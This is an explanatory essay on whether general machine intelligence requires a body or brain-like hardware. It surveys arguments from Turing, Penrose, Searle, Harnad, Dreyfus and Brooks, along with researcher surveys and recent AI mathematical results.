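# Does general machine intelligence need a body or brain-like hardware?

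## What the question asks

General intelligence is the capacity to learn and perform well across a very wide range of tasks. Humans have it, at least by human standards, and several companies are trying to build machines that have it too. Much of their effort goes into large language models, which are neural networks that engineers train mainly to predict text, and often train further on images, computer code or practical tasks. These models run on ordinary digital chips in data centres. They have no body, and the chips work rather differently from a brain. Some researchers think neither fact matters. Others expect the lack of a body or of brain-like hardware to keep such machines from reaching general intelligence, however much text and computing power engineers give them.

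Researchers disagree about what "a very wide range" covers, especially whether it includes physical tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. In *What's Stopping Us Achieving Artificial General Intelligence?*, Efimov, Dubrovsky and Matveev include the physical world in their definition, while *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) argues that a general notion of intelligence should not depend on any particular kind of body. Consciousness is a separate question, because a machine might perform every task well without feeling anything.

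### A body, or a brain-like chip

People often confuse the question of whether a general intelligence needs a body with the question of whether it needs special hardware, meaning chips that work more like a brain. Both questions arise because the clearest examples of general intelligence are animals, which have bodies and brains. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), a report from a workshop of neuroscientists and engineers, begins its case for bodies with the observation that the only agents everyone agrees are intelligent have bodies. Those agents also all have neurons, so the observation alone cannot show which of the two features intelligence depends on.

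A machine can have a body without brain-like hardware, or the hardware without a body. A warehouse robot can have arms and cameras but run on an ordinary digital computer, while a brain-like chip can sit in a rack and classify sound recordings without moving anything. Evidence that robots learn something valuable from handling objects therefore does not support the case for brain-like chips, and the efficiency of a brain-like chip is not evidence about whether machines need bodies. Computing Community Consortium (2025), an organization that promotes computing research in the United States, lists neuromorphic (brain-like) AI and embodied AI as separate items among six possible futures for the field.

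### Turing's two routes

Both questions go back at least to Turing (1950), in which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed to test machines by whether they could pass for a person in written conversation. At the end of the paper, he asked where the builders of intelligent machines should begin. They could start with a very abstract activity such as chess, or they could give the machine "the best sense organs that money can buy" and teach it English as one teaches a child, by pointing at things and naming them. Turing did not know which approach was right and wanted people to try both.

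Both were suggestions about where to start, not claims about what intelligence requires. Turing came closer to such a claim a few pages earlier, when imagining a "child machine" that a teacher would educate. It would have no legs and possibly no eyes, but this did not much trouble Turing, who cited Helen Keller, the American author who lost her sight and hearing as an infant, as evidence that teaching can succeed as long as teacher and pupil can somehow communicate in both directions.

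Turing was even more confident about hardware. Estimates of the brain's storage capacity then ran from 10<sup>10</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> binary digits. Turing leaned towards the low end and guessed that 10<sup>9</sup> would be enough to play the conversation game well. Machine parts comparable to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than the cells themselves. He thought the remaining problem was mainly one of programming.

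### How a GPU works, and how a neuron does

Turing's comparison looked at storage and speed. It left out energy, and energy is where most of the later argument about hardware begins.

A neural network stores what it has learned as weights, numbers that set how strongly one unit of the network affects another. To produce a word, a large language model multiplies a huge number of weights by incoming values and adds the products. Many of these operations do not depend on one another. Companies widely use GPUs (graphics processing units) to train and run AI models because these digital chips can do many such operations in parallel.

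The weights mostly sit in memory, apart from the circuits that do the multiplying, so they have to be moved before the chip can use them. To send a signal along a wire, a chip must charge the wire, and the wire takes far more charge than the transistor gate at its end. Carver Mead, an engineer at the California Institute of Technology, has made this point for decades, and wrote in a 2023 retrospective that digital hardware spends most of its energy on moving data. A signal that leaves the chip for the circuit board takes at least a hundred times more time and a thousand times more energy than one that stays. While the data are moving, the arithmetic circuits may be idle.

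In the following sections, "conventional digital hardware" means programmable chips, such as GPUs, that compute with discrete values and mostly keep memory separate from processing.

A brain is arranged differently. Its basic cell, the neuron, receives signals from other neurons through junctions called synapses, which vary in strength. When enough input arrives close together, the neuron fires a spike, a brief all-or-nothing electrical signal that travels on to further synapses. This activity also changes the synapses. *Toward Low SWaP Cognitive Agents* (Bihl, 2025; SWaP stands for size, weight and power) describes one widely used model, in which a synapse's strength changes when the neurons on its two sides spike in close succession. So the synapse both holds part of what the brain has learned and takes part in the computing, and the brain does not have to fetch its weights from somewhere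 else.

The design of a neuromorphic chip copies features of nervous systems, such as spikes or memory placed beside computation. Mead founded the field in the late 1980s with a silicon retina, a chip modelled on the light-sensitive tissue of the eye. In *Neuromorphic electronic systems* (1990), he set out the general idea of using the physics of a device to do the calculation. For example, a digital circuit adds two numbers by switching many transistors on and off according to the rules of binary arithmetic. In an analog circuit, where a signal can take any value in a range, two currents that flow into the same wire add up by themselves. Mead proposed building whole systems from such elementary effects.

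One drawback of analog components is that they differ slightly from one another, so the circuits must keep adjusting to their own irregularities. Mead saw this as useful, arguing that a system that adapts to its own parts is well on the way to learning about its surroundings. He also claimed that the circuits would use much less power and better tolerate faulty components. Stanford University's *Our Technology*, a page from a laboratory that continued this work, cites Mead's 1990 forecast that, in the decades to come, a computer would need ten million times as much energy to carry out one instruction as the brain needs to activate one synapse. An instruction and a synaptic activation are different amounts of work, so anyone who uses this figure has to decide how many synaptic activations are equivalent to one instruction.

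Bihl notes that the current generation of neuromorphic chips includes digital designs as well as analog ones, and that both use heavily simplified neurons. Someone who holds that intelligence needs brain-like hardware therefore has to say which similarity to the brain matters. It could be the spikes, the analog signals or the location of the memory, and a chip may have one of these without the others.

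### Bodies, simulated bodies and grounding

From here on, embodiment means having a physical body with sensors and actuators (motors, grippers and other parts that act on things) in continuous feedback with the physical world. A robot that pushes a cup, sees it slide and adjusts its next push is embodied in this sense, but a security camera is not, because it senses without acting. Perlo, Robev and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Embodied AI* between embodied AI, which learns from the physical world and acts in it, and "virtual AI".

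Virtual embodiment means having a simulated body in a simulated physical world. An example is a software robot that learns to walk in a program that computes gravity and friction. Falls don't damage any hardware, and the program can often run faster than real time, but the robot can learn only the physics that the programmers included.

Grounding is the connection between a system's symbols or internal states and things outside the system. On many accounts, a program that stores the word "kettle" only by its relation to other words has no grounding. A program that also links the word to camera images of kettles has at least the beginnings of it. A body supplies plenty of grounding, but whether other things can also supply it is disputed.

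Some of the disagreement in this debate comes from writers using the same words differently. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, define embodiment as "spatial presence in the physical world" and conclude that intelligence does not require it. Fellous and colleagues hypothesise that general intelligence does require embodiment, but their definition of an embodied system includes a "physical, biological, or simulated" one. A software robot in a simulator is therefore embodied by their definition but not by Ma and Narayanan's, and the two papers are much closer than their conclusions suggest. They still disagree about an agent with no body of any sort, such as a language model that works through websites and files, which Ma and Narayanan think could be intelligent.

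### Three strengths of "need"

The word "need" is at least as ambiguous as "body". In *Why AI needs a "body" to truly understand the world*, McNulty (2026) reports on a group of neuroscientists who want the next generation of AI to have a sense of embodiment, to improve its reasoning and safety. They may be right, but embodiment can improve a machine's reasoning without being something the machine needs. The claim that a machine needs a body has at least three versions, which differ in strength.

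| Strength | What it means | An example from the debate |
|---|---|---|
| In principle | General intelligence is impossible without it | Efimov and colleagues define general intelligence as an ability of a robot, so a machine without a body fails at any price |
| In practice | Nobody could feasibly build general intelligence without it | Critics object that digital environments carry too little information to stand in for the real world |
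| For low cost | General intelligence without it would merely be more expensive | Fellous and colleagues recommend neuromorphic hardware as a way to run AI on very little power |

The distinction between needing a body in principle and needing one in practice helps explain the position of Ma and Narayanan, who reject the first claim and partly accept the second. In reply to the objection that digital environments provide too little information, they call the shortage "a practical constraint, not a theoretical one". They also concede that artificial intelligence will probably arise first in embodied systems, because a rich and consistent simulated world is so hard to build.

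Most of the disagreement is between the second and third strengths of the claim, over what is infeasible and what is only expensive. Some claim strict impossibility, but these claims tend to rest on a definition, as with Efimov and colleagues, or to go further than the data support. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) accepts that human concepts develop from sensing and moving, but says that the strong claim about disembodied systems "goes beyond the available evidence".

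The difference between an expensive machine and an infeasible one is a matter of degree. A machine that uses ten times as much electricity as a rival is expensive, but one that would use more than a continent generates is infeasible, even though it is physically possible. Much of the answer therefore depends on quantities that change whenever chips, simulators or training methods improve.

### What researchers say when asked

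No survey so far has included exactly this question, but two come close. One is part of a March 2025 report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. According to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025), 24 experienced researchers worked on the report and 475 others answered the survey. Only 31% of the 475, about 150 people, chose to answer the questions about embodied AI. Of these, 75% agreed or strongly agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). When asked whether such research requires robots or can be done in simulated worlds, 52% said robotics was useful and 20% said it was essential.

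These respondents selected themselves, as AAAI points out, and people who skip questions about embodiment probably care less about it. A respondent could also think embodiment is important for research without thinking it is necessary for general intelligence. Even the chapter that argues for embodied AI describes a body as a sufficient basis for learning how causes work, "but not strictly necessary".

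*Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey, run between November 2024 and January 2025, that asked researchers which criteria from a list were relevant to their own use of the word "intelligence". It received 303 complete responses, mostly from academics, and language processing and machine learning were among the best-represented fields.

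| Criterion | Relevant to intelligence | Lacking in current language models |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization (handling new types of data and situations) | 86% | 54% |
| Interaction with a physical or virtual environment | 45% | 43% |
| Embodiment (being situated in a physical environment) | 23% | 53% |

Embodiment was the only criterion that more respondents found missing from language models than found relevant to intelligence. Many respondents seem to think that these models have no body but that this doesn't count against their intelligence. About twice as many found interaction with some environment relevant as found interaction with a physical one relevant, which suggests that a sizeable group thinks contact with a world matters but a body does not. However, respondents could select as many criteria as they liked, and calling a criterion relevant is a weaker claim than calling it required.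 The list also had no entry for hardware, so the survey doesn't show how researchers divide on brain-like chips.

The arguments fall into four positions. The first is that ordinary digital computers are enough, because intelligence consists of processing information and conventional chips can do all the processing required. The second is that a machine needs a body, because without sensing and moving among physical things it would lack the common sense and skills that make intelligence general. The third falls between these two and holds that a machine needs only to interact with an environment that responds to its actions, which could be a simulator or the internet. The fourth is that a machine needs brain-like hardware, because the brain's abilities depend so closely on how it is built that conventional chips could not feasibly reproduce them all.

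## The case that ordinary digital computers are enough

The theoretical argument for ordinary computers is much older than the machines that now seem to bear it out. It goes roughly as follows:

1. A single general-purpose machine, given the right program, can carry out any procedure that someone could spell out in exact rules.
2. As far as anyone knows, computation can approximate the physical processes of the brain to any precision needed.
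3. Intelligence consists in what a system does with information, whatever its material.
4. So a digital computer with the right program could be generally intelligent.

The conclusion that ordinary digital computers are enough applies only in principle. Critics who favour brain-like hardware object that a program nobody could afford to run does little to settle whether general machine intelligence needs such hardware.

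### One machine for every procedure

In the 1930s a "computer" was usually a person who did calculations. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, compared such a person to a very simple machine. The machine reads a tape one square at a time and is always in one of a finite number of internal conditions. Its current condition and the symbol it reads determine, according to a table of rules, what it writes or erases, whether it moves one square left or right, and which condition it enters next. Turing's first example uses four conditions to print 0 and 1 alternately forever, skipping a square after each digit.

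Turing argued that these few operations include all those that people use to compute a number. Long multiplication, for instance, consists of reading digits, remembering a carry and writing digits.

Turing then showed how to write any machine's table of rules as a string of symbols, which can go on a tape. He designed one machine that reads another machine's table from its tape and follows those rules step by step, and so prints whatever the other machine would have printed. This is the universal machine, and we would now call the table on its tape a program. Apart from its limited memory, a laptop is a universal machine. Ma and Narayanan rely on this when they argue that engineers can swap one computer's hardware for another's without changing the result of a computation.

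The Church–Turing thesis, named after Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, holds that a Turing machine can work out anything a person could work out by following exact rules with pencil and paper, given unlimited time and paper. The usual view is that the thesis can't be proved, because it ties an informal idea to an exact one, but the philosopher Saul Kripke and some others have argued that it can. Turing thought that all arguments for it were fundamentally "appeals to intuition".

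Many writers have credited Turing with much more than this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote that Turing had proved his machine could compute any function that any computer of any design can compute. Turing proved only that the universal machine can compute whatever any *Turing machine* can compute. The thesis concerns people who follow rules by rote, and a brain may be doing something else. The philosopher Jack Copeland calls treating the thesis as proof that computation can approximate a brain the Church–Turing fallacy, and *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy* traces what may be the earliest example to the mathematician John von Neumann. The claim about the brain therefore needs evidence of its own.

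### Can a computation imitate a brain?

Brains seem to work by cause and effect, and scientists already simulate some of their chemistry and electrical activity. On that basis, *Computation and the Brain* treats brains as formally equivalent to a Turing machine. Nobody has yet found a brain process that computation cannot approximate, though a future discovery could change that. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a much stronger principle, that a universal machine can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. The argument for digital computers requires only that they can approximate brains.

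One reason to doubt that digital computers are enough is that voltages and chemical concentrations in the brain vary continuously, while a digital machine stores only a limited number of digits. In 1971 Fred Abramson described a Turing machine whose squares can each hold any real number, with infinitely many digits, and proved that it can generate functions that no ordinary Turing machine can. If brains used quantities of unlimited precision, a digital computer might not be able to match them.

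The usual reply is that brains are noisy. If a signal in the brain ranges over 100 millivolts and random fluctuations blur it by about one millivolt, a receiver can distinguish only about 100 levels. Seven binary digits are enough to label them all, and any further digits would record noise. In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, the philosopher Chirimuuta (2026) doubts that conventional machines will match the brain, but accepts that noise limits analog signals. In Chirimuuta's example, someone who signals by holding a forearm at different angles can send far more messages than someone who only raises or lowers it, but no more than the observer can distinguish.

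The same goes for changes over time. Ma and Narayanan cite a theorem showing that samples taken at twice the highest frequency in a signal are enough to rebuild the signal exactly. Neither this argument nor the reply from noise requires nature itself to be discrete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* points out that some physicists have proposed that nature is discrete, contrary to most mainstream physics.

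Noise could soon make a simulation of a particular person diverge from what that person actually does, because small fluctuations can grow. In the discussion under *AI and the Church-Turing Thesis* (Elwes, 2012), one commenter guesses that many of the brain's random fluctuations become large enough to notice, as they do in the weather. But the person's own brain would also have done something different with slightly different noise, and would have been no less intelligent. A simulation with random fluctuations of the right size would do one of the things the brain might have done.

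In this argument, the brain is only evidence that at least one suitable program exists. Engineers don't have to simulate a brain, and there may be other suitable programs that are much simpler.

### Penrose's objection from Gödel's theorem

The physicist and mathematician Roger Penrose denies that any such program exists. Some well-defined problems are beyond every Turing machine. For example, no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. Penrose goes further. According to Conscious Entities' *Computation unlimited* (2013), he claims to have proved that mathematicians having original mathematical thoughts are not computing.

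The argument starts from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The theorem covers any set of axioms and rules that a computer could apply, that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and that never leads to a contradiction. For any such set, Gödel showed how to construct a true statement about whole numbers that it cannot prove.

Suppose that some program, F, captures every method mathematicians use to establish truths. Mathematicians trust their own methods, so they believe that F never proves anything false. They can therefore construct Gödel's statement for F and see that it is true. F cannot prove that statement, which contradicts the assumption that F captures all their methods. Penrose concludes that mathematical understanding depends on physics that no computer can imitate, and he has looked for that physics in quantum effects inside the brain.

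Most logicians who have examined this argument reject it. The standard reply is that Gödel's statement is true *if* F is free of contradictions, and a program can prove that conditional claim just as a person can. To do better than the program, mathematicians would have to know that F is free of contradictions. It is hard to see how they could, since F would be an enormously long description of their own reasoning, and they might not even recognise it as theirs.

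F might also contain contradictions, because mathematicians sometimes "see" things that are false. In January 2013 Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof about the invariant subspace problem, a famous question about infinite-dimensional spaces. According to the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), a gap was found within days and the two withdrew the paper. The answer they had announced also later turned out to be wrong. Penrose responds to such examples by saying that mathematicians can correct their mistakes, so their methods are sound in the ideal case. But that makes his argument about an idealised mathematician, when a machine only has to match real ones.

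Turing answered an earlier version of the objection in 1950 by pointing out that nobody had shown the human intellect to be free of the limits that apply to machines. That still seems right. If Penrose turned out to be correct, neuromorphic chips would not obviously help, because a digital computer could simulate any chip that works by known, computable physics. A body would not obviously help either, unless it used the non-computable physics he proposes.

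### Chess in wood, ink and voltage

The argument so far supports the claim that a computer could imitate what a brain does. Whether the imitation would be intelligent is a separate question, and people usually start answering it with games.

Two people can play chess with wooden pieces or by post, writing each move in ink, or they can leave the game to two computers that store the position as voltages. If the moves are the same, it is the same game. A bottle cap can replace a lost bishop, because the rules fix only how each piece may move and what counts as winning. The philosopher John Haugeland called this property medium independence. A process has it when any material with enough distinct states will do. Puffs of smoke would make poor chess pieces because they would not stay where the players put them, but beyond such minimal demands, in Haugeland's words, "nothing specific about the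 medium matters".

Many things lack this property. Gualtiero Piccinini, another philosopher, contrasts it with trapping a mouse. Mousetraps come in many designs, but all of them must be rigid enough to hold a mouse. The rules of chess set no such physical requirement for the pieces.

Functionalism is the view that intelligence, like chess, is medium independent, which means it doesn't require any particular material. According to functionalists, a mental state is defined by its role, which consists of what causes it, how it combines with other states and what behaviour it leads to. The belief that it is raining, for example, typically comes from seeing rain, combines with a wish to stay dry and leads someone to pick up an umbrella. Anything that plays this role is that belief, whether it is made of neurons or transistors. Hilary Putnam, who developed the early version of this view, compared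 mental states to the states of a Turing machine. A physical task such as cooking does depend partly on materials, because something has to hold the pan, but the program that controls the arm could still be medium independent.

Putnam later produced one of the best-known arguments against this picture. Suppose a simple program alternates between two states, A and B, switching every minute for seven minutes. Any physical object, such as a pail of water, is in a different exact physical state at every moment between 12:00 and 12:07. We can therefore label all its states in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes "A", and all its states in the second, fourth and sixth "B". Under these labels, the water has gone through the states of the program. If that is all it takes to run a program, then every object runs every program of this kind, and the claim that intelligence is a matter of running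 the right one is empty.

Copeland and the philosopher David Chalmers reply that whether a system runs a program also depends on what it *would* have done in other circumstances. If an opponent had moved a knight instead of a pawn, a chess computer would have entered a different state and answered with a suitable move. Putnam chose his labels afterwards to fit what the water happened to do, so they don't specify what it would have done otherwise. This reply seems to be enough here, because an intelligent system has to respond well to situations that nobody arranged in advance, and relabelling a pail of water can't make it do that.

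John Searle (2002) raises a different problem, granting that a computer could simulate the operations of the brain but denying that the simulation would understand anything. In Searle's thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese follows a program for handling Chinese symbols and gives the right answers without understanding a word. Searle concludes that rules for arranging symbols are never enough for meaning. But general intelligence, as defined at the start, is a capacity to learn and perform well, and the person in the thought experiment performs well. The objection bears on that capacity only if a lack of meaning eventually leads to bad performance, as many who argue for grounding think it does.

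Chirimuuta doubts that chess is a good model of the brain. Engineers built digital computers to carry out formal systems, which are sets of symbols with exact rules, as in chess, but brains did not evolve for that purpose. When neuroscientists write a computational model of a brain area, they leave out most of what is there, so the medium independence of the model does not show that the brain itself is medium independent. This is a good objection to inferring from such models that the brain runs a program. The case for digital computers does not need that inference, because it requires only a program that performs as well as a person, by any method.

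### What machines on ordinary chips have done

None of this shows whether anyone could find such a program. Penrose chose mathematical insight as the clearest example of something computers can't do, so recent mathematics is a good place to look for evidence. In mid-2025, according to Fortune (2026), AI models first solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. Within a year they were answering questions that professional mathematicians had failed to answer for decades.

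In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946 about how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives about 2*n* such pairs, and a suitably rescaled grid gives slightly more. Erdős conjectured that for any positive number δ, however small, the count stays below *n*<sup>1+δ</sup> once *n* is large enough. The model found arrangements, for infinitely many values of *n*, that exceed this bound for one fixed δ. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014. The construction uses algebraic number theory, a field that few people expected to matter for a question about points on a plane. OpenAI (2026) describes the system as a general-purpose reasoning model that the company had neither trained specifically for mathematics nor aimed at this problem.

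Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the mathematical tools were not new. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, agreed that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". Much good human research also relies on existing tools, often by finding that one works where nobody had tried it.

In late November, Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs of another long-standing conjecture within hours of each other. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, are different. They are related to the classes in the better-known P versus NP problem, which remains open. As Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains, both proofs concern the permanent, a number found by multiplying and adding entries of a square table. The AI systems proved that, as the table grows,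 no method of the kind Valiant studied can keep computing the permanent quickly.

Then, on 2 December, Anthropic published a solution to the invariant subspace problem, which Gallardo and Cowen had failed to solve. In a space with finitely many dimensions, every linear transformation (over the complex numbers) maps some line through the origin into itself. The problem is whether, similarly, every bounded transformation of an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the kind of space physicists use in quantum mechanics, maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero point and the whole space. An internal version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, proved that the answer is no by constructing a transformation that has no such subspace, in an argument that takes five pages. Go Check Yourself, a website that re-runs published proofs, put the formal version through three separate proof-checking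 programs. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reports that all three accepted it and confirms that the formal statement matches the original question.

Other results depended more on sustained work than on a single idea. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. Working largely on its own for 11 days, Claude produced 13 million lines of code and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (2026), by Matt von Hippel, a physicist turned science writer, describes a challenge from theoretical physics. Von Hippel wanted a task that was hard because of the amount of calculation, since nobody can tell in advance how hard a new idea is to find. He chose a calculation about particle scattering in a simplified theory, at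 a level of precision that seemed out of reach. Claude completed it about a month later.

Models of this kind have no bodies and run on conventional digital hardware. Chirimuuta, who opposes the view that such hardware is enough, describes standard neural networks as running on digital GPUs, and OpenAI's announcement of the Erdős result mentions no special equipment. One counterexample would be enough to show that research-level abstract reasoning does not require a body or a brain-like chip, and here there are several. This conclusion does not depend on functionalism or on any theory of how the brain works. Someone who agrees with Penrose could still insist that the machines find proofs without understanding them, but then understanding is evidently not needed to prove theorems that people who have it had tried and failed to prove.

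Abstract reasoning is only part of general intelligence, however, and mathematics suits these systems unusually well. As OpenAI points out, mathematical problems are precise and people can check the proofs. That also makes it easier to train a model by trial and error. A manager deciding which of two feuding colleagues should lead a project has no comparable way to check the decision. Von Hippel's challenge was outside pure mathematics, but it also had an exact answer.

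The results also involve no physical skill. Ma and Narayanan, who think intelligence does not require such skill, acknowledge that AI still faces Moravec's paradox, in which computers handle chess and mathematics fairly easily but need enormous resources for tasks people find easy, such as grasping an object.

Learning during use is another gap. Companies usually fix a model's weights before they release it. The model can still use what it reads. While working on the invariant subspace problem, for example, Claude read a construction from a related result that OpenAI had released the month before, and the final paper acknowledges it. But spending weeks on that problem would slightly change how a mathematician thinks, while a model with fixed weights keeps only what ends up in its notes or in later training. The chips are not obviously the cause. A GPU can change weights at any time, and the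 difficulty is finding a training method that lets a model keep learning without degrading what it already knows.

The hardest of these questions to settle is how much the models' abilities depend on people. Ma and Narayanan attribute the fluency of language models partly to "unfathomably large amounts of human text". The people who wrote that text had bodies, and perhaps the models reason well about space and number because the text contains what those people learned by moving around and handling things. If so, intelligence may have needed bodies somewhere in its history, but it would not follow that each new machine needs its own, just as students can learn geometry without repeating the land surveys from which it grew.

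## The case that general intelligence needs a body

Some researchers expect a generally intelligent machine to need a body of its own, because they think learning through text what people learned with their bodies is not enough. Their arguments come from fields as different as philosophy and robotics. Some of these arguments, if sound, show that general intelligence is impossible without a body, while others show at most that a body would make it easier to achieve.

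### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

In Searle's thought experiment, a person follows a program for handling Chinese symbols and understands none of them. The psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked what else understanding would require. Suppose someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each entry leads only to more Chinese characters, so the learner never reaches anything they understand.

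Harnad admitted that an adult might just manage to learn Chinese as a second language from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Scholars have deciphered ancient languages in roughly this way, but they already had a first language and some idea of what people write about. Learning Chinese as a *first* language from the dictionary seemed impossible to Harnad, and a program that handles symbols purely by their shape is in that position. In a footnote, Harnad argued that even the whole of Chinese literature would not be enough. Learning from a whole literature is close to how engineers now train language models.

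Harnad's solution was to tie some words to the senses. To use the word "horse", a system first needs internal copies of the patterns that horses produce on its sensors, so that it can tell one view from another. It then needs a detector for the features that horses share and donkeys lack. A neural network could learn this detector from examples, with feedback on the right names. Once "horse" and "stripes" have meanings, the system can learn new words from descriptions that use them. Someone who has never seen a zebra, but has read that it is a horse with stripes, could recognise one at first sight.

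The argument is meant to hold in principle, since no amount of extra text would connect the learner's words to the things they refer to. But it does not quite show that the learner needs a body. A camera and a learning network would be enough to ground "horse", and Harnad left motor skills out of the 1990 proposal because he assumed they would work in much the same way. He did want a test that covers more than conversation. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), a dialogue with the language model GPT-4, he still distinguishes a machine that matches people only in words from one that also matches them in dealing with objects.

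It is also an argument about meaning, and Harnad claimed less about performance. In another footnote, he wrote that grounding is strictly a problem for models of the human mind. If ungrounded symbols produced all the intelligent behaviour that engineers wanted, there would be no reason to demand that the symbols mean anything to the machine. Harnad only suspected that grounding would improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision, and his evidence was the blunders of the programs of the time. For example, a program could describe a scene sensibly and then get wrong whether a telephone stays in the room when its user hangs up and leaves.

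*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad's target was symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules for combining symbols. He thought neural networks, which include language models, were part of the solution. Other writers have since extended the grounding problem to other kinds of internal representation, according to *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022). Some philosophers reply that a network can get its grounding without a body, a claim the next section covers.

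### Knowing what matters

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who began criticising AI in the 1960s, based his argument on skill instead of meaning. A learner driver is given rules, such as changing to second gear when the speedometer reaches ten miles an hour. Later the learner changes gear by the sound of the engine, which no description can replace. With more experience, the learner notices so many things that might matter that driving becomes exhausting, and has to choose a plan and ignore whatever is irrelevant to it. An expert who takes a bend too fast simply eases off. In *Intelligence without representation*, Dreyfus (2002) argues that the expert relies on a huge stock of familiar situations, each with its own response, rather than applying the beginner's rules faster.

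Dreyfus and his brother tested this on Julio Kaplan, a former junior world chess champion. Kaplan played a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move while adding up numbers read out at about one a second. The adding left him almost no attention for working out moves, but he more than held his own, as Dreyfus reports in *The Current Relevance of Merleau-Ponty's Phenomenology of Embodiment* (1996).

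Marvin Minsky, who led the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thought a few million stored facts would give a machine common sense. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) argued that the difficulty was knowing which facts matter at a given moment. Someone betting on a horse normally looks at its age, jockey and past results. But the result may depend on whether the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or whether the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. Minsky suggested giving the program a description of each typical situation, with a list of the facts that usually matter in it. But the program would need another description to recognise which situation it was in, and so on without end.

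This argument against rules does not yet involve the body. Dreyfus thought that neural networks largely escaped it, because training changes their weights and leaves no rules to look up. His argument for the body concerns what a network learns from its examples. Any two things are alike in countless ways, so a network may pick up a similarity that no person would care about. Dreyfus argued that people generalise alike partly because they have similar brains and partly because they have similar bodies. Their similar bodies mean that they all encounter things within reach early and often, and that much the same outcomes satisfy them. He thought a network with no front or back, and no feelings about failure, would almost certainly generalise differently and seem "hopelessly stupid" to people.

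That prediction has held up poorly, at least for work done in symbols. One likely reason is that Dreyfus overlooked text as a source of human similarities. Text reflects how people sort the world according to what matters to them, so a network that learns to predict it has to pick up much of that sorting. Dreyfus had also made an exception for some abstract skills. The 1996 paper grants that a being without a body could master chess on an imagined board, provided it could somehow perceive the position and act to change it. Dreyfus's argument is stronger for everyday know-how, such as driving or moving around a kitchen, because people never write down much of what they know about these activities.

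Dreyfus accepted that a program could in principle do without a body if it included a model of one like ours, along with its needs, pains and cultural background. But he thought such a model had no chance of ever being built, so his claim was that general intelligence needs a body in practice.

### Robots without a central model

Most mobile robots of the early 1980s built a map of the room, planned a route on the map and then followed the plan. If someone moved a chair in the meantime, the plan was wrong. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, dropped the central map. The robots that Brooks (1991) described in *Intelligence Without Representation* kept checking their sensors instead, and worked without supervision in ordinary offices. Brooks built up their control in layers:

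1. The lowest layer avoids collisions. A ring of sonar sensors measures the distance to nearby objects. If something is directly ahead, the robot stops. Otherwise the layer treats each object as if it were pushing the robot away, adds up the pushes and moves the robot in the resulting direction.
2. The next layer makes the robot wander. Every ten seconds or so it picks a random direction, combines it with the pushes from the lowest layer and sends the motors the result, which replaces the lowest layer's own command.
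3. The third layer explores. When the robot is idle, this layer looks for open space in the distance, blocks the wandering and sends the robot towards that space, still by way of the circuits that avoid obstacles.

Brooks got each layer working before he added the next, and the lower layers keep running. If a person steps into the robot's path, the robot swerves without any decision by the exploring layer. That layer only measures how far the robot has actually moved and corrects the heading. No part of the robot holds a full model of the room. A later history, also called *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes Brooks's complaint that critics had overstated his position. He had rejected the representations of traditional AI but allowed "partial models of the world".

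Brooks supported the design with an argument from evolution. Life took around three billion years to get from single cells to insects, but only a few hundred million more to produce people who write and do algebra. Brooks inferred that sensing and moving are the hard part and that reasoning is fairly simple once they are in place, so he thought engineers should start by building machines with insect-level abilities.

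This argument supports a practical need for a body, because it concerns the order in which people could build an intelligent machine. Machines have since developed in a different order. They can prove theorems that mathematicians could not, but they still struggle to grasp unfamiliar objects. Brooks was right that movement is harder than it looks, but machines evidently did not have to master it before they could reason, at least when they could learn from what people have written.

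The layered robots also stayed closer to insects than Brooks had hoped. Dreyfus, who also disliked central models, compared them to ants because they responded to a few fixed features of their surroundings and did not learn. Brooks then joined a project to build Cog, a humanoid robot that was supposed to talk and handle objects. Cog met none of its goals, according to Dreyfus, and ended up in a museum. Today's robots rely heavily on learning, and a later section covers what they can do.

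### Concepts from bodily experience

The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued that phrases such as "prices rise", "moods sink" and "the theory has shaky foundations" show how people build abstract concepts from physical experience. A child who pours water into a glass sees the level go up as the amount increases. The child comes to link "more" with "up", and later applies that link to prices, which have no height. On this view, reason grows out of bodily experience rather than being a set of abstract laws that the body obeys.

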